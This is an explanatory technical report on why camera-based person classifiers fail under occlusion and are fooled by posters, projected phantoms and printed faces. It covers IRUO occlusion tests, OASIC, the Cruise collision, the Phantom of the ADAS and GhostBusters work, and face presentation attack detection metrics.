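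Kassaw and colleagues conclude that no network had a particular advantage with hidden objects, because those that did best on unobstructed pictures generally did best on obstructed ones too. On the full test set, every network in the table lost 29 to 35 percentage points of accuracy. The losses differ more as a share of each network's accuracy on unobstructed pictures. Swin with Mixup kept about two-thirds of its accuracy, while CompositionalNet kept less than half. If a builder can fit only a small convolutional network on the chip, improving it on ordinary pictures will probably help with partial views, but a large gap between the two will remain.

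Occluders with holes, such as fences and foliage, cause more trouble for networks than for people. In a further test with grey boxes, grids and slanting lines, Swin nearly matched people when solid boxes hid much of the object, but fell well behind when grids and lines did. When 70–90% of the object was hidden, the highest level tested, the researchers put the difference between solid and open occluders at about nine percentage points. Only five people took part in this test, each classifying 50 images.

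The size of the holes and bars also mattered. Occluding squares of four pixels or less widened Swin's deficit, while squares of eight pixels or more had less effect. Kassaw and colleagues offer a likely but unproven explanation. Swin starts from patches four pixels wide, so a large square covers some patches completely and leaves others untouched, while small squares obscure at least part of nearly every patch.

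In the toy scorer, the same amount of occlusion can have different effects. A solid board over half of a full body leaves 12 or 13 cells with evidence 1, which is enough for the scorer to answer "person". A mesh screen over the whole body also hides half of it, but affects all 25 cells. If the broken outlines reduce each cell's evidence to 0.3, the total is only 7.5, and the scorer misses a person a colleague would recognise at once through the mesh.

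### Pasted boxes and real obstacles

Researchers often paste artificial occluders onto pictures because it is easy and they know exactly how much they have hidden. IRUO allows a comparison with real obstacles. Swin, trained without Mixup, had an accuracy of 89.1% on unobstructed pictures, 88.3% when white boxes covered up to half of the object, and 75.1% with real obstacles. Plain boxes were easier than real obstacles for every network except ViT, whose accuracy was 65.9% with real obstacles and 41.1% with white boxes.

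Some of the difference may arise because the researchers pasted boxes onto unobstructed pictures, whereas pictures with real obstacles may also be more crowded. But the networks ranked in much the same order whichever occluder the researchers used. Pasted boxes therefore seem adequate for choosing between two networks, but not for predicting how often either would miss a person behind a desk.

### Training on incomplete objects

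One remedy, Cutout, covers a random area of each training picture with grey and keeps the label, so that a network can't rely on any one part of the body. However, the grey area may completely cover a small figure and leave a picture of an empty room labelled "person". Engineers who know where the people are can avoid this by checking that part of each person remains visible.

CutMix fills the area with a piece of another training picture and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. This suits networks that name objects, but it conflicts with the aim of an occupancy sensor. Suppose a patch showing legs covers a tenth of a picture of an empty office. With 1 for "person" and 0 for "no person", the mixed label is t = 0.1, and the loss

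−t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p)

is smallest at p = 0.1. Training would push the classifier towards answering "no person" to a picture of someone's legs. A sensor's builders would need to change the rule so that any visible part of a person keeps the label at 1.

In the IRUO tests, CutMix and the related method Mixup, which blends two whole pictures, had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy under real occlusion. On the subset that people also classified, with more than half of the object hidden, CutMix raised DeiT's accuracy from 72.3% to 73.4% and lowered ResNeXt-50's from 62.0% to 58.2%. Mixup raised Swin's from 74.4% to 77.2%.

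On the full test set, CutMix raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy from 26.7% to 48.4% when zebra-striped boxes hid more than half of the object. When real obstacles hid more than half, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 48.0%. An engineer who tested only with striped boxes would not have seen that the improvement did not carry over to real obstacles.

Another method, Deep Feature Augmentation, records how a network's internal features change when something hides an object and applies similar changes during training. Its inventors reported better accuracy under occlusion, but it gave mixed results on IRUO. Kassaw and colleagues suggest this may be because the original experiment used the same artificial occluders in training and testing, while theirs did not.

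Training on crops addresses truncation more directly. Srivastava and colleagues added crops to the training pictures of a small network and found fewer cases where a slight change to the crop changed the result, with a reduction of more than 12% for 12-pixel crops. Standard methods for preventing a network from memorising its training set, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, had a similar effect. Many of these cases remained after either approach.

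### Looking for parts, or filling them in

Compositional networks, or CompositionalNets, are designed to recognize objects by their parts. They group a convolutional network's features into a dictionary of typical parts, then assign each region of the picture either to an object or to an occluder, which is something blocking the view of it. In principle, this lets the network identify an object from its visible parts alone, without counting a desk in front of a person as evidence that no person is there.

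Ignoring the object in the way would not be enough in the toy example. If the desk fills 20 cells and the scorer ignores them, the mean for the woman's legs rises from 5/49 to 5/29, or 0.17, which is still below the 0.2 needed. The scorer would also have to require less evidence when less of the room is visible.

CompositionalNets did better than ordinary convolutional networks in earlier tests on vehicles. On the full IRUO test set, however, they came last at every level of occlusion, scoring 66.7% when nothing was hidden and 32.1% when more than half of the object was. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that the greater variety of objects and scenes caused the poor results. People also vary more in shape than cars do, since they bend, sit and wear loose clothes. Good results on vehicles are therefore weak evidence that a part-based design would find a person at a desk.

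Before a network learns any labels, masked pretraining trains it to reconstruct patches removed from pictures. To do this, it has to learn which parts usually occur together, such as shoes below trousers. Gijzen and colleagues attribute much of transformers' resistance to occlusion to this kind of training, but do not measure its effect separately. They note that accuracy still falls when an obstacle hides much of the object or has a strong structure of its own.

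### Masking the occluder

OASIC deals with distraction and lost information in separate steps. Gijzen and colleagues tested it on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models, with pasted foliage, smoke and rubble hiding up to 90% of the picture.

1. A program called AnomalyDINO compares each picture with clean reference photographs, one for each car model. It gives every pixel a score A between 0 and 1 for how unlike a car it looks, and OASIC treats a high score as a sign of an occluder. The program doesn't need to know in advance what kind of occluder to expect.
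2. OASIC picks a cut-off for the scores by Otsu's method, which chooses the value that best separates them into a low group and a high group.
3. It paints every pixel above the cut-off mid-grey, which removes the distracting pattern.
4. It estimates the severity of the occlusion as the average score over all the pixels: ŝ = mean(A).
5. It selects a classifier from a pool. Each member of the pool learned from pictures with random grey areas covering up to a certain share, in steps of ten percentage points. An estimate of 0.62 would select the one trained with up to 60% covered.
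6. The selected classifier names the car in the masked picture.

The pool is useful because no single classifier was best at every level of obstruction. Each did best on pictures with about as much hidden as the maximum in its training. The toy example can reproduce both parts of the method. Masking the desk raises its evidence from −0.1 to 0, which brings the woman's probability back from 0.20 to 0.27. A second scorer for heavily obstructed pictures, with s = 10m − 1, then gives p = 0.505 and the answer "person". If that scorer were used on every picture, it would also report a person wherever a coat filled five cells.

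The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of the picture hidden and measured the area under the curve, which is larger when accuracy stays higher as more is hidden. OASIC's area was 23.7 points larger than that of a network trained on clean pictures and 18.5 points larger than that of one trained on pictures with pasted vegetation. Training on pasted vegetation alone therefore added only 5.2 points. Masking and the choice of classifier each contributed to OASIC's result.

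The masks became less reliable as occlusion increased. One measure of their quality is the chance that a hidden pixel gets a higher score than a visible one, which would be 50% with guessing. As the hidden share of the picture rose from one-fifth to four-fifths, this chance fell from 95.6% to 66.8% for vegetation and from 94.4% to 58.4% for rubble. With four-fifths hidden by vegetation, a rival program prompted with the word "vegetation" did better, at 73.9%.

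Every picture in the car tests contained a car, so whatever looked unlike a car could reasonably count as an obstacle. That assumption would not hold for a person classifier in an empty office, where everything looks unlike a person. If the method worked there as it does on cars, it could grey out most of the room, estimate severe occlusion and select the classifier trained to recognise people from the least evidence. The method is also far too large for an occupancy sensor, since its pool consists of up to eleven large transformers and the smallest chips have room for a network of only a few hundred kilobytes.

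### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her, stopped for a moment, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The taxi had several cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and its software tracked objects over time. The system was far more capable than a single-image classifier, but it also had trouble with a partial view of a person.

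The software correctly classified and tracked the pedestrian until the Nissan hit her. Within a second of that impact, it was classifying and tracking her only intermittently, and it last identified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. Immediately before contact, only her raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on. The software had detected something in the road ahead and began to brake, but the taxi slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour before it hit her.

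The most damaging error was in her tracked position. Because the detections were inconsistent, the tracking data placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and the software classified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It could have stayed where it was, in the outermost lane, but because of a mistake in its map, the software did not classify the spot as a stopping place.

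While the car dragged her, her feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on its left side. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Classifying them correctly might not have been enough to change the outcome. Exponent found that the intermittent classification before the impact did not contribute to the car's later movement, because the collision software treats any object that isn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. The software's failure to locate her correctly, both at impact and under the car, did contribute. The partial view mattered mainly because it left the software with the wrong position for her.

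In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) puts more weight on the design. The software had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away, then behaved as if she were no longer there. The robotaxi also started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before a remote operator could assess the scene. Koopman argues that no car should move after a collision until its software has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. Losing track of a person would then be a reason to stay stopped, even if the software failed to recognise a leg. Cruise later updated the software and issued a recall.

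A fault signal from the wheels ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software responded to this mismatch by stopping the car. Koopman notes that without the signal, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

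## Why a picture of a person is taken for a person

In the second office, the sensor reports a person because a poster of a man hangs opposite the camera. If the man in the poster fills 25 cells of the toy scorer's grid with full evidence, the poster gets p = 0.96, the same as a live person photographed close up.

Raising the classifier's threshold doesn't help, because any threshold high enough to reject a poster of a man would also reject the man himself if he stood in its place.

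### How a camera flattens a scene

A camera records the direction each ray of light comes from, but not how far the light has travelled. In a simple camera with focal length f, a point X metres to the right of the line of sight, Y metres above it and Z metres away appears in the image at

u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z

Doubling a point's coordinates X, Y and Z leaves its image coordinates u and v unchanged. A 1.8-metre man four metres away therefore fills the same part of the picture as a 90-centimetre print of him two metres away. So does a life-size print four metres away. *Exploring the potential of combining time of flight and thermal infrared cameras* (2016) lists this loss of dimensional information as one reason people are hard to detect with ordinary cameras.

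The legs under the desk were difficult because the engineers' training photographs included few like them, but the poster may be difficult because it closely resembles those photographs. Advertisers usually photograph people well lit, facing the camera and unobstructed, so a poster may look more like the training photographs than most pictures of the office's staff do. If so, a method that flags unfamiliar inputs would be unlikely to flag the poster.

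"Is a person shown?" and "Is a person present?" have the same answer for nearly every photograph in an ordinary collection, so a classifier trained to answer one learns to answer the other almost as well. The answers differ for a poster of a man with nobody nearby. A classifier always gives the same output for the same pixels, so if the man and his poster produced identical images, it would be wrong about one of them however it was trained. Real images of the two differ slightly. Labelling posters "no person", as Wake Vision does by default, can work only if those differences remain in the picture, and Wake Vision's scores for depictions suggest only a small benefit.

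Larger models make the same mistake. Gomez-Donoso, Castano-Amoros and colleagues (2022) point out that an object detector, a program that finds and labels the objects in a picture, would label a real person and a person on a billboard alike. They consider this critical for self-driving cars because cities are full of posters, bus shelters and advertisements. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows a detector of the R-CNN family marking the people in a billboard advertisement as pedestrians.

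The same happens with flat pictures of vehicles. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested images on the road surface that look three-dimensional from an approaching car. Several detectors classified them as real vehicles. One, YOLOv5, responded mainly to the textures of the wheels and rear edges, which a flat picture reproduces well. The study found a correlation of about 0.97 between ordinary images and the illusions.

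### Clues that give a picture away

Several physical differences between a person and a picture can still reach a sensor, but each has conditions under which it disappears.

| Clue | What gives the picture away | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | A border or frame surrounds the figure | The figure is a cut-out, the print fills the view, or the border is too thin to see |
| Glare | One reflection runs across both the figure and its background | The paper is matt or the light is soft |
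| Surface texture | Print dots or screen pixels are visible | The camera is too far away or too coarse |
| Size | The figure is too large or small for its distance | The print is life-size, or the distance is unknown |
| Place | The figure floats halfway up a wall | The poster reaches the floor |
| Parallax | The figure and the wall shift together as the camera moves | The camera is fixed, or a real person is leaning against the wall |
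| Stillness | The figure doesn't move for hours | The picture is a video or is on a vehicle, or a real person is asleep |
| Depth | The figure is as flat as the wall | Glass or a mirror disturbs the measurement, or the figure is a statue |
| Heat | The figure is as warm as the wall | A screen or sunlight has warmed the picture |
| Radar | The figure has no echo separate from the wall's | Furniture produces echoes of its own, or a real person is keeping still |

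The clues within a single image are the weakest for a small sensor. Suppose its camera takes images 96 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. An image of a wall four metres away covers a width of 4.6 metres, so each pixel covers nearly five centimetres. A poster frame two centimetres wide spans less than half a pixel, and print dots are far too small to register. A sharper camera would help, unless the software shrank each image to 96 pixels wide before classifying it.

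An office camera on a bracket also gets no parallax, because it never moves. It could instead recognize pictures by their stillness, since no employee stands in one spot for days. But it would have to wait a long time before ruling a figure out, because a sensor that did so after ten motionless minutes would turn down the heating on someone who was asleep or reading.

### Measuring depth

Two cameras side by side provide parallax without moving. If they are b metres apart, a point at distance Z appears in slightly different places in the two images, separated by a disparity of

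d = fb/Z

For the 96-pixel camera above, f is about 83 pixels. With the cameras six centimetres apart, the disparity is 2.5 pixels for a person two metres away and 1.25 pixels for a wall at four metres, which is enough to tell them apart. A person standing almost against the wall, at 3.7 metres, has a disparity of 1.35 pixels. This is only a tenth of a pixel more than the wall's, so at this resolution the person could easily be mistaken for a poster.

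Software can also estimate depth from a single image, using patterns learned from many others. This is cheaper but much less useful against posters, because the estimate relies on the same visual evidence that misleads the classifier. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared single-image programs with stereo programs, which match points between two images, on 617 real images of painted surfaces, printed pictures and videos playing on screens. Five stereo programs had disparity errors of more than five pixels at 2.6% to 6.5% of pixels. For the best single-image program, the share was 24.7%, even after the researchers had used the true depths to correct its scale. Some of that gap may come from training, since the researchers fine-tuned models on their own illusion images before the test.

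A second viewpoint is useful only if the software relies on it. Yao and colleagues also tested two large networks, Dust3R and VGGT, which combine matching with a learned guess from a single image. Both were wrong on about 37% of pixels, which the researchers attribute to a strong bias towards that guess. Stereo matching also does poorly on glass and mirrors. On another dataset, the stereo program RAFT-Stereo had an error rate of 8.6% on ordinary surfaces and 47.5% on transparent ones. A poster behind glass might therefore be harder to measure than an uncovered one.

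Guesses from one image also depend on how much of the surroundings is visible. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and large advertisements that give an impression of depth. In one example, a depth program correctly judged a painted stretch of road to be flat when given the whole scene, but reported solid obstacles when given only the painted part. Their measure of false relief was about 861 for the illusion and 54 for an edited version without it. When a poster fills most of an occupancy sensor's view, little of the surroundings is visible, as in the cropped picture.

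### Heat and radar

A paper poster is about as warm as the wall behind it, so a temperature reading can distinguish it from a person without analyzing its appearance. *Fusion of Range and Thermal Images for Person Detection* (2016) describes a system that pairs a thermal camera with one that measures distance by timing reflected light. The software isolates moving objects from the background, then uses their average temperature to tell people from chairs, tables and doors.

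A surface can stay warm after a person has left it. *TaFall* (2026), which presents a thermal fall detector for homes, reports an overall false alarm rate of 0.00126%. In one false alarm, the detector mistook a warm patch on a bed for a body after the person had gone. Warmth that had built up on a bathroom floor caused another. A coat someone has just taken off might have a similar effect for a few minutes.

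Thermal imaging doesn't solve the problem of partial views either if the software still has to match a familiar shape. Cui and colleagues' thermal occupancy model missed the occupant in 12 of 968 test images. In the examples they show, the occupant's head was turned sideways or a gesture such as drinking hid part of the face. They suspect that too little of the face was visible.

Radar has trouble detecting people who keep still because a motionless body returns a weak signal. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) describes a system for finding people who have fallen. It divides the room into cells and reports a detection where the echo is more than k times as strong as the average in nearby cells. If k is too high, the system misses people, and if it is too low, stray echoes off other objects cause false alarms. The researchers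 tuned k on data from one of their subjects. An alarm in a real home would need more than a single radar frame.

Adding a sensor also requires a rule for when it disagrees with the camera. Suppose the office company adds a heat sensor that works perfectly. If the software reports a person only when both the sensor and the camera detect one, the poster and the coat no longer cause false alarms, but the software still misses the woman at her desk because the camera does. If one detection is enough, the software finds the woman, but the poster and the coat still keep the heating on. Using the heat sensor alone would correct all three errors but make the camera unnecessary, and a real heat sensor would have errors of its own.

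### Projected pedestrians and split-second signs

Carmakers face the same decision with more at stake. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems with phantoms, their term for pictures without depth that a projector or screen presents as real objects. One system was in a Tesla Model X, which could brake and steer by itself. The other was the Mobileye 630 PRO, which alerts the driver and is used in cars such as the Mazda 3, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*.

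In the main pedestrian test, the researchers projected a picture of a person onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 miles per hour. The dashboard displayed a pedestrian, and the car automatically slowed to 14 miles per hour. The Mobileye system notified the driver of a projected road sign as if it were real. An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) reports that phantoms could cause a car to steer into the oncoming lane.

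The researchers then measured how briefly a phantom could appear and still have an effect. They placed a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla and projected stop signs for durations from one video frame (about 41 milliseconds) to one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. In a separate demonstration, they stood a 42-inch television on a closed campus road to represent a digital billboard. A stop sign appeared for half a second in the corner of a fast-food advertisement, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. According to the project's website, the car also stopped for a sign that lasted 125 milliseconds.

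These experiments show what the systems could do under favourable conditions, but not how often they would do it in traffic. The pedestrian test took place at low speed, and sunlight would have washed out a projected image. A printed poster would remain visible by day, but the experiments didn't include one.

The Tesla braked even though its other sensors, radar and ultrasonic, can't have detected a solid body where there was only light on the road. Nassi and colleagues think this is probably the result of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the software treats an object as real even if only the camera detects it. The policy makes sense because a car that ignored every pedestrian its radar missed would eventually hit one. Braking for a picture is usually less dangerous than failing to brake for a person, although sudden braking can also cause a crash.

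Nassi and colleagues argue that phantoms work because the detectors were never trained to distinguish real objects from fake ones, and that a programmer cannot fix this by adding one more rule. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes a similar point about false lane markings projected onto a track, which it describes as exploiting a model's intended function rather than a weakness in it.

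### GhostBusters

The researchers also built a countermeasure, GhostBusters, which uses only camera images. After a detector finds a road sign, four small networks each examine a different aspect of it.

1. The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
2. The surface network receives the sign in full colour and looks for signs of projection, such as bricks or leaves showing through.
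3. The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
4. The depth network receives the optical flow, a map of how far each part of the image has moved between frames. As the car drives, near objects shift more than distant ones, while a flat picture shifts as one piece.

A fifth network combines the other four. It takes their internal features as input rather than their final classifications, so it has more information than a simple vote would use. At least two of the four disagreed on 90% of the samples, which suggests that they were using different evidence.

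In the test, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same job detected 97.6%, also without false positives.

The researchers chose the decision threshold to produce the zero, and the test set had 5,108 images. Even if every image had shown a real sign, zero errors would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about one in 1,700, at the usual 95% confidence limit. That rate would matter because a car passes a great many signs, and dismissing a real stop sign could be fatal.

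The training and test images also came from the same collections, split 80% to 20%. The real signs were filmed on night drives through city streets, and the phantoms were projected onto nine surfaces. A good result on these test images doesn't show how well the system would work in daylight, on other surfaces or with printed pictures.

The test also didn't cover people. The depth network might do better with people than with signs, because a projected pedestrian lacks the depth of a real one, while real signs are flat too. Context would probably be less useful, since people turn up almost anywhere and road signs stand in predictable places.

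In the office, most of the method's advantages disappear. The poster gives off no extra light, the fixed camera creates no optical flow by moving, and a 96-pixel image is too coarse to show the surface detail. Only context is left, and it doesn't help because a figure standing beside an office door is not suspicious. The networks have about a million weights in total, which would take up 1 MB at one byte each, four times the size of the 250 KB person classifier that Espressif supplies for its chips.

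### A face on the side of a bus

In November 2018, a traffic camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo captured the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the appliance maker Gree Electric, from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus. The system flagged her for jaywalking, although she wasn't there. Li, in *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*, reports that her face appeared on a huge street screen used to shame offenders. According to the South China Morning Post, the screen also displayed text stating that she had crossed on a red light.

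The system matched the face to the right name but wrongly treated the person as present, so a more accurate face matcher would have led to the same accusation. A simple movement test would not have prevented the error either, because the bus carried the face through the junction. Measuring depth might have, since the face was as flat as the panel around it. Face recognition systems that unlock phones or doors use liveness checks to distinguish a real person from a picture.

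The police deleted the picture. Li reports a promise to upgrade the system completely, while Tang (2018) reports that the police had already upgraded it. Neither report describes the change, so the case is good evidence that the error occurred but not that anyone fixed it.

### A wall painted as a road

A picture can also hide an obstacle. In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y towards a wall painted to look like the road and sky behind it. George (2025) reports in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* that the car hit the wall, while a Lexus fitted with Luminar lidar stopped. The Tesla's camera-based system treated the painted road as a real one. This was a missed obstacle rather than a false alarm, but the cause is the same loss of depth. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classes the event as a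 hazard rather than an incident, because the wall was a styrofoam test object and nobody was hurt.

Critics quickly disputed the method, as Hawkins describes in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*. Some viewers believed that Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, was off, but footage that Rober released later shows that it was on a few seconds before the crash. It switched off just before impact, which Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* treats as a known and dubious behavior of the system. US safety investigators had found the same pattern in 16 earlier crashes but, as Hawkins notes, no evidence of bad intent. A shutdown in the last fraction of a second doesn't explain why the car hadn't braked earlier.

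Other objections are harder to dismiss. The speed is 39 miles per hour in the published video and 42 in the later footage, which suggests more than one take. Luminar supplied the Lexus and promoted the video, though Rober said he received no payment. He also tested Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. Hawkins replies that both depend on the same cameras, but better software can make better use of their images, so the test can't show how Full Self-Driving would have performed.

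A second YouTuber, Kyle Paul, then tried Full Self-Driving on a closed course. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that a Model Y with Tesla's older computer and software version 12.5.4.2 failed to detect the wall on every attempt, and Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck with newer cameras, a newer computer and version 13 stopped by itself every time. But the wall was less convincing than Rober's, and PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) adds that daylight was fading during the Cybertruck's runs, which made the wall stand out more.

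The Model X that braked for a projected pedestrian had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which Tesla began removing from its cars in 2021. Newer Teslas therefore have fewer ways to check what their cameras detect, but they have sharper images and different software. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a study of face recognition, concludes from the phantom experiments that higher-resolution sensors become easier to deceive with high-quality fakes unless they have suitable defences. The Cybertruck's performance suggests the opposite, since a sharper camera also records more of a fake's flaws. But the cameras, computer, software and light all changed between Paul's two sets of runs, so his test can't show how much the sharper images contributed.

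## How face recognition systems detect printed photographs

Face recognition has the longest record of measuring defences against printed pictures. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's public test collections back to 2010, when the NUAA Imposter Database compared the real faces of 15 people with printed photographs. Later collections added phone and tablet screens, masks, more cameras and different lighting.

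### A second check beside the matcher

A face matcher decides whether a new picture and a stored one show the same person, so a good print of the right person's face will match. Holding a photograph, screen or mask up to the camera in place of a live face is called a presentation attack. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which matchers accepted printed and replayed faces over 90% of the time, with few exceptions. Matchers that did better on live faces seemed more vulnerable. Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026) point to a likely reason in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*. Engineers build matchers to tolerate blur, poor light and turned heads, and the same tolerance helps an imperfect copy to pass.

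A separate program, the presentation attack detector, checks whether the face is live. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Lorenz, George and Marcel, 2026) describes it as usually running before the matcher. The detector typically computes a liveness score from a crop of the face, and the system lets the user in only if that score is above a threshold and the matcher also finds a match.

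A detector can use texture, reflections and estimated depth to recognise both posters and screens. For screens, it can also look for moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera photographs a grid of pixels. Video adds movement and the faint, regular changes in skin colour as the heart pumps blood through the face.

Passive detectors use only the picture or video, while active ones ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) lists further options for devices with special hardware, including near-infrared light, flashing lights and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance.

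### Attacks accepted and live faces rejected

The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live faces that it rejects as attacks. For an occupancy sensor, accepting a poster would be a false alarm and rejecting a live person would be a miss.

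Suppose a test consists of 1,000 live faces and 200 printed photographs, and the detector rejects 30 of the live faces and accepts 10 of the prints. Then

BPCER = 30/1,000 = 3%

APCER = 10/200 = 5%

and the average of the two is 4%. Research papers often report only this average, under the name ACER or HTER. A detector that accepted everything would be right on 1,000 of the 1,200 pictures, or 83%, but its average error would be 50%, the same as for guessing.

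With these error rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare, as with the person classifier in the storeroom. If 100 of a bank's 100,000 logins were printed-photograph attacks, about one in 33 rejected logins would be an attack. Ngan and colleagues report each algorithm at two thresholds, one that rejects 1% of live faces and one that accepts 1% of attacks.

Evaluators also need a rule for pictures that a detector fails to process. Ngan and colleagues count each failure as a detected attack, which raises BPCER if the face was live. One algorithm in their test failed on 1.6% of live pictures, so no threshold could lower its BPCER to 1%, and Ngan and colleagues list its APCER at that setting as 100%. At a BPCER of 2%, it missed only 1% of printed and displayed photographs.

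### From one dataset to the next

Detectors can be nearly perfect on new pictures from the collection they were trained on. On OULU-NPU, a collection recorded with six phone cameras, the detector in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026) accepted no attacks and rejected 0.83% of live faces. Its average error on another collection, Replay-Mobile, was 0.0%.

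Lorenz and colleagues tested how well detection works on datasets not used for training. They used four standard datasets: MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU. All contain live faces, printed photographs and faces shown on screens, but they differ in cameras, lighting and materials. DeepPixBiS, a network designed to detect attacks, had an average error of 7.9% when trained and tested on MSU-MFSD. On the other three datasets, its error ranged from 36.5% to 49.7%, with the highest close to the 50% expected from guessing.

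Researchers also tested 24 large general-purpose image networks, leaving each network unchanged and training only a final layer on top. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the best of them, InternViT-6B, has billions of weights but still had an average error of 4.4% on MSU-MFSD and between 14.7% and 45.3% on the other three datasets.

Training on several datasets helps much more. In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, by training a small set of added weights. During part of the training, they blanked out 30% of each picture and had the network predict the missing features from the rest. Feng and colleagues instead retrained all of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures. The table gives the detectors' average errors on datasets not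 used to train them.

| Detector | Source | Training datasets | Average error on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS | Lorenz and colleagues | 1 | 36.5–49.7% |
| InternViT-6B, final layer only | Lorenz and colleagues | 1 | 14.7–45.3% |
| Adapted CLIP | Yusuf and colleagues | 1 | 11.4% |
| Retrained DINOv2 | Feng and colleagues | 2 | 8.3% and 12.1% |
| Retrained DINOv2 | Feng and colleagues | 3 | 7.6% |
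| Adapted CLIP | Yusuf and colleagues | 3 | 3.7% |
| Adapted CLIP | Yusuf and colleagues | 4 | 2.4% |
| I-FAS | Feng and colleagues | 3 | 1.3% |

The first two rows cover only detectors trained on MSU-MFSD, while most of the others are averages over several combinations of datasets, so small differences between rows mean little. The effect of adding data is clearer within one method. When Feng and colleagues added a third training dataset, their detector's error fell from 8.3% to 4.5% on CASIA-FASD and from 12.1% to 7.4% on OULU-NPU. I-FAS has the lowest error in the table. It combines an image network with a language model and has about 3.1 billion weights, compared with 87 million for the retrained DINOv2.

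Some of these figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Feng and colleagues set their detector's threshold using the test pictures, at the point where the two error rates are equal. A bank can't do that, because it doesn't know which of its users are attackers.

### Why a new camera or printer causes errors

A presentation attack detector is trained on images made with particular printers, screens and cameras in particular rooms. Yusuf and colleagues write that a cue separating live faces from attacks within one dataset may reflect how the researchers recorded the pictures as much as the attack itself. If every print in the training set came from the same printer, the detector can do well by detecting that printer's dot pattern. A finer printer may not leave the pattern, and a camera that smooths its pictures may erase it. Moiré depends on both the screen's pixel grid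 and the camera's, so changing either can alter or remove it.

The threshold can also stop working even if the detector still ranks live faces above prints. Suppose its raw scores average 3 for live faces and −2 for prints, and its makers set the threshold at 0.5. They then switch to a camera that removes fine texture, and every score rises by 3. Live faces now average 6 and prints average 1, so most prints pass as live. A threshold of 3.5 would separate the two groups again, but the makers need labelled pictures from the new camera to find it.

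Detectors can also make more errors on live faces. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive detectors on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three models of phone. The vendors had set their detectors to reject about 1% of live faces, and the researchers checked whether the rate stayed below 3% on every phone. Seven detectors stayed below 3% in office lighting when a member of staff guided the volunteer. Four did when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in near-darkness.

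One of the detectors rejected no live faces in office lighting, but in low light it rejected 66% of them on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that low light would raise a typical detector's BPCER, the share of live faces it wrongly rejects, from 1.4% to 5.4%. They didn't test attacks, but they warn that a company with many rejected customers may loosen its threshold, which would let more attacks through in good light too.

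Feng and colleagues tried to prepare their detector for such changes by altering its training pictures. They kept a picture's label when they simulated camera shake or low resolution, but changed it to "attack" when they simulated print colours or moiré. They also pasted patches of live faces into attack pictures and kept the "attack" label. This avoids the problem with CutMix's mixed labels, since a small region can determine the correct label for the whole picture.

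### Government tests

Howard and colleagues point out another weakness of public datasets, which is that developers can train on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids this by testing on pictures it keeps private. In 2023, Ngan and colleagues tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 21,000 live pictures and nine kinds of attack. For one kind, they used 1,417 pictures of people holding up a printed photograph or a tablet.

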